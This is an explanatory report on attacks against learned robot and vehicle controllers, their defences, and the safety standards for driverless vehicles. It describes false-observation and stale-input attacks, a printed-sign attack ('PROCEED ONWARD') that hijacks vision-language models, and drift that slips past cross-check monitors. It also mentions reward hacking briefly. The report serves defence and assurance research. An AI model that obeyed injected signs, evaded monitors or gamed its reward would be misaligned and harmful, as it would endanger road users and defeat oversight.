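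A fleet needs to run for about 3,000 hours in total, or 30 hours for each of 100 robots, without a dangerous run of late actions to show, again with 95% confidence, that such runs happen less than once in 1,000 hours. Those hours should include conditions that slow computers and networks, such as heat, heavy processor load and crowded radio channels. The result would still cover only accidental delays.

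## How far false observations can mislead trained controllers

Unlike a delayed camera image, a false observation may show something that never happened, and an attacker can choose a new one at every step to suit what the machine is doing. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training, as someone planting a backdoor must. A wrong position reading can make even a sound, well-tested policy steer the machine into a wall.

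### A false reading in a true world

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and later studies build on their formulation. The machine's true state is s, but the attacker shows the policy a false state ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of allowed alternatives. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the machine's next state depends on that action and the true state s.

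B(s) usually limits the attacker to shifting each measurement by at most ε. The harm depends on how sharply the policy reacts. Suppose the lane-keeping car, without delay, steers back by K times its measured offset at each step, and the attacker can falsify that offset by up to 10 centimetres. A constant 10-centimetre error moves the car only 10 centimetres off centre. If K is 1.5, reversing the error at every step makes the car swing 30 centimetres to each side. If K is 0.8, no sequence of errors can keep the car more than 10 centimetres from the centre.

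Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. The attack can lower a policy's expected total reward by at most

2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R · D

where R is the largest possible reward in one step, and D is the largest change that an allowed false reading can make to the probability of any group of actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 182 × R × D. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the total can never exceed 10R, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 5.5%. It supports training policies to react smoothly, but it promises little about policies that react sharply.

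### Why a safety constraint gives no guarantee

Safe reinforcement learning limits unsafe behaviour only on average. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that if breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best permitted policy reaches the limit exactly.

Suppose careful driving earns a reward of 100 per trip with an average of 2 violations, while reckless driving earns 150 with 22. If the limit is an average of 5 violations per trip, a policy can drive recklessly on 15% of trips, which brings its average to exactly 5 and its reward to 107.5. Real training doesn't mix driving styles so crudely, but maximising reward also uses up the whole allowance, which leaves no room for sensor errors.

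This lets an attacker push the controller past the limit by choosing false observations that raise its reward, because any policy that earns more than the best permitted one must break the limit. An engineer who monitors only the reward would see the controller doing better than usual.

Liu and colleagues also bounded the extra cost from a single false observation:

2Lε · C · (p + γ/(1−γ))

Here L measures how fast the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, C is the largest cost of one step, and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step. At γ = 0.9 the second term in the bracket is 9, while p is at most 1. Avoiding unsafe states therefore lowers this bound by at most a tenth, and any further reduction has to come from a smoother policy, which has a smaller L.

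Monitors that read the same sensors as the controller don't solve the problem either. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARMOR* that a drone with a forged satellite position can leave its route through a series of commands that each pass the safety check of a shield or barrier function.

### An attack built from recordings

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how little an attacker needs to know about a controller. Their attacker had 20 recorded episodes of the controller working safely, but could not see its parameters or test observations on it beforehand. The attacker could practise in a matching environment, and during the attack could read and alter every number that entered the policy.

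The attacker trained three models on the recordings and the practice runs. One scores how much a state differs from the states in the safe recordings, another is a stand-in for the unknown policy, and the last predicts what the machine will observe after a given action. At each step, the attack software adjusts the current observation 25 times, looking for the change that would lead the stand-in to the next state that differs most from those in the safe recordings. It then feeds the altered observation to the real policy.

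Tests of the attack covered five simulated environments, with three values of ε in each. Cost is roughly the number of steps in which the machine broke its safety rule. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in MetaDrive.

| Environment | Safety rule | Largest ε | Cost without attack | Cost with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Stay inside a side boundary | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | Stay in a corridor, below a speed limit | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
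| DroneCircle | Stay inside a side boundary | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | Stay in a corridor, below a speed limit | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | Stay below 10 km/h | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused more violations than every other attack with equal access to the controller. Those other attacks only added random noise, so this is a modest test. The three exceptions were at the smaller values of ε in CarRun and DroneRun. In 7 conditions, the new attack caused more violations than both of the attacks that used the controller's internal estimates of reward and cost, which is a harder test. In MetaDrive, the reward stayed within 4% of normal throughout.

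Keeping a controller's own recordings secret would not help much. Attacks learned from a different controller doing the same task typically caused about as many violations as attacks learned from the target's own recordings.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small physical car on an indoor track. Its policy, trained on the car itself, received 128 numbers summarising the camera image, plus the speed and turning rate. With ε at 0.1, the car left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random noise of the same size and all 20 runs without an attack. Two other attacks used the same stand-in policy but tried only to change its actions as much as possible, and they forced the car off the track in 10 of 25 runs. Both access and aiming at danger therefore mattered.

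The car was real, but the researchers made the changes in software, after the camera image had been converted to 128 numbers. They did not try to produce the same changes by putting a light or object in front of the camera, so it is unclear whether that is possible.

### Old readings from one input

An attacker can also mislead a policy with real but outdated readings. In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) froze several driving policies that took two inputs, one with the camera image and the other with the speed and planned route. They let an attacker replace one input with its value from ten steps earlier, so the policy received inputs from two different times.

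The attacker was a learned policy that earned a reward when the car crashed. It saw the car's inputs and the action the driving policy would normally have taken, but not the driving policy's parameters. It could make 30 replacements in an episode of at most 50 steps. The tests took place in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

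| Driving policy | No attack | One input delayed at random times | Both delayed at random times | Altered pixels | Learned timing and choice of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Policy based on a vision-language model | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 62 |

Random delays did little harm, even though they used nearly all 30 replacements. The learned attacker used about 24 against PPO and caused three times as many collisions as the stronger random attack. Tests with random delays can therefore make a policy look much safer than it is against an attacker that chooses its timing. Xiong and Chang trained their version of DARRL, a method for resisting false observations, only on correct observations, so their results provide little evidence about how well the defence works. The 62% figure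 comes from only one policy of its type.

Every replaced input was a real reading, so a check for implausible values would pass it. A check on its age would catch it unless the attacker can forge the timestamp. Xiong and Chang note that the usual software for combining sensors compares only message timestamps and doesn't check whether the contents match. They cite an earlier attack, DejaVu, in which a one-frame delay between camera and lidar reduced an object detector's accuracy score by 88.5%.

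### Three degrees on a legged robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for failures in a policy that controls ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy had worked in caves and on snowy mountains and had rarely failed. They trained an attacker to make the robot fall by combining false orientation readings, adversarial speed commands and small forces on the feet.

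None of these was enough alone within the limits the researchers set, but any two together were. On the physical robot, orientation errors of up to 3° combined with hostile commands tipped it over, and the researchers had to stop it before it hit the ground. Errors of up to 2° did not tip it over. This leaves little margin, because the robot's own orientation estimate was wrong by almost 3° at times while it walked on a flat indoor floor, and such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground.

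A natural error of 3° would seldom follow the damaging sequence or coincide with the wrong commands, but this also makes the weakness hard to find with ordinary tests. The researchers tried four standard push tests on a simpler policy, and none made it fall in 1,000 simulated trials, while a trained attacker succeeded every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes to topple the simpler policy with a joystick, and three succeeded.

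### Deceiving the sensor from outside

The attacks described so far require access to the machine's software. An attacker without that access has to interfere with the sensors, for example with forged satellite signals, sound that disturbs a gyroscope or a laser aimed at an optical sensor. Dash and colleagues simulated attacks like these on a learned quadcopter controller. In one, the forged satellite position drifted by 1 to 20 metres over up to a minute. A quadcopter flown by an ordinary policy crashed in every run, both under this attack and under false gyroscope readings.

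Subtler spoofing can do less damage. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) simulated an attacker that distorted where obstacles seemed to be but avoided jumps that would trigger the drone's navigation checks. The attack mainly led to inefficient routes rather than failed missions.

A printed sign can mislead a controller without any electronics, even though the camera records the sign correctly. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes CHAI, an attack that optimises a sign's wording, colour and placement so that a vision-language model treats it as an instruction. The attack succeeded more than 87% of the time on a physical robot vehicle, which drove on towards an obstacle when shown a sign that said "PROCEED ONWARD". In simulation, it made a drone choose a crowded roof for an emergency landing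 in 68.1% of attempts.

Meaningless patterns can also mislead trained controllers. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) added a patch covering 5% of the simulated camera image. OpenVLA, a robot model that uses one camera, failed every task. The model π0, which also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, failed between 30% and 71% of tasks, compared with 2% to 41% without the patch.

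| Study | Place of the change | Type of controller | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Software | Reinforcement learning | Simulation and small car |
| Xiong and Chang | Software | Reinforcement learning, and one policy based on a vision-language model | Simulation |
| Shi and colleagues | Software | Reinforcement learning | Simulation and legged robot |
| Dash and colleagues | Simulated sensors | Reinforcement learning | Simulation |
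| CHAI | Printed sign | Vision-language models | Simulation and robot vehicle |
| Xu and colleagues | Patch in a simulated image | Vision-language-action models | Simulation |

In these studies, the physical trials against reinforcement-learned policies used changes in software, while the physical trial with a real object targeted a model that reads text. Together, the results don't support the claim that a printed sign could topple ANYmal, whose policy doesn't read text.

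### Adversarial training and smoother policies

Adversarial training, which exposes a policy to attacks while it learns, can work well when the training attacks resemble the later ones. Shi and colleagues retrained the ANYmal policy with a 5% chance of facing the learned attacker. New attackers that could falsify the robot's orientation readings by up to 5° then failed to topple it, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The retrained policy followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

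Adversarial training works much less well against unfamiliar attacks. In tests by Dash and colleagues, an adversarially trained drone policy completed 82% of its missions under satellite spoofing. When they trained it only on gyroscope attacks, it completed 5% of its missions under spoofing and crashed in 70% of runs. Their own method, ARMOR, learns to estimate the drone's condition from the last 200 steps of sensor readings. Against the same unfamiliar attack, it completed 70% of missions and crashed in 5% of runs.

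Zhang and colleagues' remedy, regularisation, instead penalises a policy during training if a small change in its observation changes its action. Fan and colleagues compared both defences against their own attack. The table shows the average cost at ε = 0.10. Each figure comes from one trained policy. The labels kl, klmc and klmr stand for three versions of regularisation.

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
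|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, reward-raising attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, cost-raising attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularised, kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

Adversarial training helped somewhat in CarCircle but seemed to increase the cost in DroneRun. Part of that increase may be accidental, because the attack was unusually weak against the ordinary DroneRun policy. Regularisation reduced the cost everywhere, but it also halved the normal reward in DroneRun, from 1,137 to 553. A policy that hardly reacts to its observations is difficult to mislead but may perform its task poorly. The researchers excluded one regularised policy because it earned almost no reward even without an attack.

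Driving more slowly was a less demanding defence. Some more cautious CarRun policies earned 7% to 15% less reward but had no violations at ε = 0.10 or below. At 0.20, their violation scores were between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. Keeping a margin from the limit therefore helped far more than the theoretical bound suggests. Adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings before releasing them was unreliable, and in DroneRun it sometimes made the attack many times more damaging.

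In tests by Xu and colleagues, adversarial training of the image-processing part of OpenVLA, a robot model, lowered its failure rate under their patch from 100% to between 39% and 91%, depending on the group of tasks. An older type of patch still caused failures in 59% to 97% of attempts.

### Checking one sensor against another

A cross-check can limit how far an attacker can move a single reading, but small errors can still add up. Suppose a car compares each satellite position with the one it expected from the last fix a second earlier, and rejects differences of more than 0.5 metres. An attacker who shifts the position by a further 0.3 metres each second passes every check, and after a minute the reported position is wrong by 18 metres.

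Comparing the distance travelled over the whole minute with a wheel sensor's measurement works better. At 10 m/s, a wheel sensor accurate to 1% is at most 6 metres out after 600 metres, so the engineer can set the alarm at 6 metres. The attacker can then falsify the distance by at most 12 metres without triggering the alarm, and by that much only if the wheel sensor has its largest error in the same direction. This gives the designer a figure for ε, though the reading may still be wrong. The check fails if the attacker can also alter the wheel data, as someone inside the perception software probably could.

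### Proving safety for every error up to a limit

Once designers have a limit on observation error, they can try to prove that no error within it causes harm. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train a policy on sets of observations. At each step, the software calculates a region containing every action the policy could choose in response to any reading within ε of the true one. Training rewards good performance and penalises large regions.

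After training, a separate program calculates every state that the machine could reach under any sequence of allowed errors. If none is unsafe, this proves that the machine will stay safe under any attack within those limits, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Policies from set-based training passed this check with errors up to nine times as large as those ordinary policies could handle. Policies from adversarial training resisted the attacks they had trained on, but their proven worst case was no better than that of ordinary policies. On a navigation task, one program verified the set-based policy in 2 seconds and the ordinary one in 423 seconds.

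The proofs covered small problems, such as a pendulum and a simplified drone with six state variables. Existing programs can't yet produce such proofs for a simulated one-legged hopper, let alone for ANYmal. The proofs also apply to the real machine only if the equations describe it correctly.

The limits differ greatly between defences:

| Defence | Disturbance covered | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
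| Retrained ANYmal policy | 5° of orientation error | Failed attacks in simulation and on the robot |
| Regularised safe policies | 0.05 to 0.20 on every input | Simulated attacks |
| ARMOR | 1 to 20 m of position drift, and errors in four other sensors | Simulated attacks |
| Set-based training | About 0.1 on every state variable | Proof for small models |

For the simplified drone, a limit of 0.1 allows errors of 10 centimetres in height and 0.1 m/s in speed. For the pendulum, it allows an error of about 6° in angle. Ordinary sensor noise often stays within such limits, and so would ANYmal's natural errors on a flat floor. The simulated satellite spoofing produced errors of 1 to 20 metres, or 10 to 200 times the drone's height limit. A sensor that fails completely can exceed any of these limits.

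An attacker who controls the software is not physically bound by ε and would stay within it only to avoid detection. A sticker or sign exceeds ε because it changes a few pixels completely, while leaving most of the image untouched. A proof that covers only small errors in each pixel would therefore give a policy no guarantee against it.

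## What safety assurance would require

A measured delay, a record of safe driving and a proof that covers small sensor errors each support only part of the claim that a vehicle is safe. The legal blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a safety case combines claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The argument sets out why the evidence is enough for the claim and which assumptions it needs. A useful safety case also lists facts that would overturn a claim, which assurance engineers call defeaters, so that reviewers know what to look for.

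### Six stages for a learned vehicle

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building safety cases for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to controllers that learn from rewards and called the result AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The method has six stages:

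1. Safety scoping sets the requirements. The vehicle had to reach the goal before its energy ran out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. Engineers then translate these requirements into terms that suit the learned component. Here the policy did all the driving, so they stayed the same.
3. Data management normally produces data sets, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data. This stage therefore produces a training plan, a test plan for the developers, and a verification plan that an independent team writes and keeps from them.
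4. In model learning, the developers write the reward function, train the policy and log their choices. The vehicle earned rewards for getting closer to the goal, with penalties for entering a zone or hitting the obstacle.
5. In verification, the independent team looks for failures. It ran 500 random missions and 250 that began 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 missions to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour for a model checker.
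6. In deployment, engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log its errors, including the sequence of states that led to each one.

| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 missions | 500 random missions | 250 missions near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
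| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommended returning to the third stage, and the vehicle never reached deployment.

The passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 missions, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true success rate from about 57% to 63%, and even with 5,000 missions the range is about 59% to 62%. The limit on steps in unsafe zones should apply to every mission, but the table gives averages. If a quarter of the missions spent 62 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none, the average would still be 15.5.

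The paper's printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points. The formulas for the model checker swap the codes for arriving and colliding. As written, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that these are misprints and that the software was correct. But a real sign error in a reward function would look the same, and someone would have to compare the log with the code to find it.

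AMLAS-RL has no specific step for timing or tampering. Its data management stage requires a simulator to reproduce the real machine's dynamics and inputs, so an engineer could add sensor delay there. Imrie and colleagues don't mention delay, clocks or attacks on the reward signal, and they assumed their simulator captured the vehicle perfectly. The only reward problem they discuss is reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour, such as always driving in reverse. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot, where delay would be harder to leave out.

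### An argument for a delivery van

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless delivery van. The company trained the policy in a simulator and then on a test track, and froze it before use. The van drives at up to 20 m/s and has the safeguards from the earlier braking example: a monitor that intervenes 49.3 metres from an obstacle, a watchdog that orders a stop when the newest lidar reading is more than 0.5 seconds old, and brakes that take hold within 0.3 seconds. The main claim is that the van is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This claim rests on six others, which would fit into the stages of AMLAS-RL.

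One claim is that the simulator and training data came from a trusted source. The company supports this with a signed record of every simulator version, starting model and data set, a code review by engineers who did not write the simulator, and a comparison of sampled steps with a second simulator. A digital fingerprint is not enough, because it would still match if the simulator had contained a backdoor from the start. A single unreviewed component would put the claim in doubt.

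The company also has to show that each reward was stored with the action that earned it. Engineers can test this by temporarily replacing the reward program with one that returns the number of the step it is scoring. In every stored record, that number should match the record's own step number, even when the computer is overloaded. The claim fails if any numbers don't match, or if rewards go missing more often after some actions than after others. Engineers still need to check the values of randomly chosen rewards separately.

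The longest delay observed in testing may not be the longest possible. In the pendulum experiment by Nesti and colleagues, all 10,000 measured round trips finished within the 4 milliseconds available. That result is still compatible with a true miss rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean a miss about every 13 seconds at one round trip every 4 milliseconds. The company therefore needs to calculate an upper limit from how the van's computer schedules its programs, then confirm it by measuring the delay from lidar reading to braking force, in hot weather and under heavy load. The watchdog is meant to catch delays that the calculation missed, and the claim is false if a reading older than 0.5 seconds ever fails to trigger it.

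To show that the van detects stale or false data, engineers have to introduce faults deliberately. They can delay the lidar, freeze its last reading, shift its clock or make the satellite position drift, and record how far the van travels before it reacts. The results apply only to faults like the ones tested. The claim that the van detects bad data would fail if a forged timestamp made an old reading look new, or if an error affected both sensors in a cross-check.

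The fallback needs its own track tests, from full speed, on dry and wet roads, with the lidar disconnected and the policy commanding the van to accelerate. The distance at which the monitor must intervene depends on how hard the van is assumed to brake. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² when a vehicle stops itself after a failure, but allows harder braking if the failure is severe. At 4 m/s² the van needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, plus the 16 metres it covers before the brakes take hold, so the monitor would have to intervene at 66 metres instead of the 49.3 metres needed at 6 m/s². A safety case that relies on 6 m/s² also fails on any road too slippery for the van to brake that hard.

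The last claim is that every van runs an approved policy. The van can check the policy's fingerprint at start-up, and the company can keep the test results for each version. The claim fails if any van runs a version that is missing from these records. Retraining the policy invalidates the evidence about how it drives, but not the evidence about the brakes. It can also invalidate the delay measurements, because a larger network takes longer to compute.

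### Three million hours without a failure

Many people would rather see a long record of safe driving than an argument like this. Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The same formula works for hours of driving. To support a claim of at most one failure per million hours, the company needs about three million hours without a failure. A thousand vans driving eight hours a day would take 375 days to reach that total. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

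The van also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly one failure per million hours, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million hours without a failure. At one failure per ten million hours, the chance is 74%. If the company retrains the policy, the count starts again unless the company can show that the old hours still apply. Simulated hours count only to the extent that the simulator resembles the road.

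The figure assumes that future trips will resemble the test trips, and an attacker can make that assumption false. Suppose the van crashes only if its lidar data arrive late in a particular kind of bend and its watchdog fails to notice, and this happens by chance once in ten million hours. The company would probably see no crash in three million hours of testing, and its estimate would be correct for ordinary traffic. But an attacker who can delay the lidar data and forge their timestamps could cause the crash at the first suitable bend. More test driving would only refine the estimate of how often the crash happens by chance.

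Engineers therefore need other evidence that the van is safe against attacks. They can prove that it is safe under every disturbance up to some limit and then show why an attacker can't exceed that limit. They can also search for failures deliberately. In the York example, 250 missions that began beside the obstacle exposed a weakness that did not show in the averages over thousands of random missions.

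### What the main standards cover

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards that arise when a road vehicle's electronics malfunction. Its software part already includes lost, delayed, repeated and out-of-order messages inside the vehicle among the faults to consider. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun blinding a camera. It also covers a perception system that works as designed but reacts too slowly to a moving pedestrian. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity. Engineers list what is worth protecting and work out how someone could attack it, so they will protect a reward signal only if they list it.

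The newest of the ISO documents is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which ISO published in December 2024 and marked for revision in February 2026. The final draft's contents list includes chapters on data sets, confidence in development tools, and retraining and re-approval. It also includes safety requirements and a model argument for supervised learning, but no heading for reinforcement learning. The published scope excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A vision-language model that scores a robot's attempts during training seems to be such a tool, so the document probably offers little help with false rewards from such a model.

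UL 4600, an American standard, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should include. It covers machine learning and changes to learned behaviour after deployment, but lets the developer choose the methods.

Vehicle cybersecurity also has binding rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including forged satellite signals, replayed messages, flooding of a vehicle's internal network, and a magnet held to a sensor. The countermeasures include checking that messages are authentic and unaltered, and comparing data from different sources. An old but genuine message could pass an authenticity check unless the check also covers its age. The list has no entry for training data, although manufacturers must also consider "other relevant threats" and manage risks from suppliers.

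In June 2026, UN regulators approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual test tools are credible, and monitor their vehicles in service, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is a template for others, such as the United States, where NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft. Both require a safety case, in which a manufacturer could address delay and rewards. China published its own mandatory standard in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and requires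 vehicles to bring themselves to a safe stop when necessary.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the vehicle's event recorder to store times with an accuracy of plus or minus one second. An investigator could not tell from this record alone whether a lidar reading was 0.3 or 0.8 seconds old when the brakes engaged, a difference that decided whether the car hit the obstacle in the earlier example. The regulation also requires tests that simulate a fault in individual units, and a late sensor could be one of the faults tested. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

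Aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning. The 2024 machine learning guidance from EASA, the European regulator, covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed during use, from "learning" AI, which changes during use.

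Two EU laws cover more than vehicles. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires protection against accidental and deliberate corruption of safety-critical software and data. It also requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, include measures against data poisoning and against feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Most of these requirements will not apply directly to cars. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Act's principles are relevant to vehicle approval and that more specific rules for AI-driven vehicles are still in preparation.

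| Standard or law | Delay | Corrupted feedback | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Yes, as a fault | Faulty sensor data and messages | No specific rules |
| ISO 21448 | As a performance limit | Misleading conditions, not attacks | No specific rules |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | If an attack causes it | If engineers identify the threat | No specific rules |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mainly through ISO 26262 | Data sets, but no heading for rewards | Retraining and re-approval |
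| UL 4600 | Within the safety case | Within the safety case | Changes after deployment |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Flooded or blocked messages | Forged messages and altered sensors | No specific rules |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Within the safety case | Within the safety case | Monitoring in service |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Through fault tests | Through safety and security analysis | Documentation |
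| EASA guidance | No specific limit | Data quality | Outside its scope |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No specific limit | Software and data | Outside assessment of safety components |
| EU AI Act | No specific limit | Data poisoning | Feedback loops and planned changes |

### Approving a policy again after retraining

The rules for cars mostly assume that a policy does not change between approved versions. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes current practice in regulated vehicle safety systems, where nothing learns in the field and retraining creates a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again. The manufacturer then installs that version under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation relies on audits, so an approval authority examines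 the manufacturer's update process as well as the vehicle.

The EU's 2022 regulation left some room for learning in use. As first published, it required manufacturers to document the data processing if a vehicle used continuous learning algorithms, but that requirement set no limit on how far the behaviour could change. The recorder must identify the software version in use during each event it stores. That works well for a policy that changes twice a year, but an authority could hardly assess every update to a policy that changes as often as the 16-robot fleet's.

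Under the AI Act, a provider can instead describe planned changes when a system is first assessed, and changes within that description do not require a new assessment. For the delivery van, such a plan might allow retraining on new streets but not a larger network, a new reward function or a higher speed. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, including some that the developers have never seen. The monitor and fallback would stay unchanged. The plan would also need a rule for withdrawing a version, because a version trained on false rewards can learn behavior that the fixed tests do not measure.

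Imrie and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Bragg and Habli for systems that adapt in use. The proposal's safety argument relies on safe reconfiguration, fail-safe transitions and continuous monitoring. This seems the more realistic basis for approving a policy that changes every few minutes, because the safety case would rest mainly on safeguards that stay the same. The case would also depend more on the claims about delay and stale data.

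### Are the existing rules enough?

Existing standards are arguably enough if engineers combine them. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers weak performance, ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds machine learning. The EU regulation already requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and able to relate them to ISO/SAE 21434. UN Regulation No. 155 applies to development as well as to finished vehicles, so it can cover a computer used for training. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the new UN rules told regulators that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. An assessor can therefore already ask how a company knows that rewards were assigned to the right actions.

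The opposing argument is that the assessor has to think to ask about delayed or corrupted rewards. If an overloaded training computer delivers rewards eight steps late, no part of the vehicle has malfunctioned, no sensor has reached its limits and nobody has attacked anything. An engineer could therefore work through the three older standards' main topics without finding the problem. The closest match is the material on confidence in development tools, but a checklist covering crashes and corrupted files in the training software could still miss a reward stored in the wrong record.

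The UN working group on AI in vehicles has catalogued 23 risks, including data poisoning and conditions that drift away from those in training. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* says that the group's draft finds current rules may need evaluation for AI-specific testing and updating, and that the group has asked for an extension until June 2027 to finish its reference document. Another group has sought permission to prepare amendments to the new driving rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

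For a vehicle whose policy is frozen before deployment, a good assessor could probably close the gap in safety assurance by adding explicit claims about how rewards were paired with actions, how old the observations were and where the simulator came from. The gap is wider for a machine that keeps learning in service. Road and aviation practice mostly avoids this problem by keeping such learning out of approved systems, and the laws that allow it do not specify how much delayed or false feedback is acceptable.

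## Which sectors are most exposed

No single limit on late or false feedback would suit every sector. When a robot arm works behind a fence, a delay of half a second may only spoil a part. A car at 20 m/s covers 10 metres in that time. Six questions capture most of what makes one sector more exposed than another:

- Is reinforcement learning in use? Bad data can also mislead a person or a conventional program, as it did in most of the real incidents below.
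- Does learning continue on the machine? Only then can false rewards change the policy in service.
- Who can reach the feedback? Anyone with a strong transmitter can disturb a satellite signal from far away, but falsifying a factory's success labels usually takes access to its network or staff.
- How quickly does an error cause harm? People can often correct a slow error in time.
- Is there a safe state to fall back to? An arm can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't.
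- How many machines share one policy? A flaw in a shared policy can appear on all of them at once.

A shared cause of failure matters even when the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis breaks down once in 100 days. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten cars stop each day, and a recovery crew can collect them. If the breakdowns all have the same cause, all 1,000 cars stop at once after 99 days without a breakdown.

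### Robotaxis that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out among moving cars, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. The Next Web (2026) describes taxis stopped in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides.

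The most specific explanation comes from a column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). According to the column, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and followed their "minimum-risk strategy" of stopping where they were, and several drivers behind them couldn't avoid a collision. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger also said that customer service had mentioned a network fault. A lost connection is plausible but unconfirmed, because Baidu had still not published a cause by early September, after the service had quietly restarted in parts of the city.

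None of these accounts explains how Baidu trained the driving policy. If the column is right, the cars stopped because of a rule for lost connections, and the policy may not have been involved. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that the Wuhan fleet had more than 1,000 cars, so roughly one in ten stopped. It is unclear why the others didn't, or how many of them were on the road that evening.

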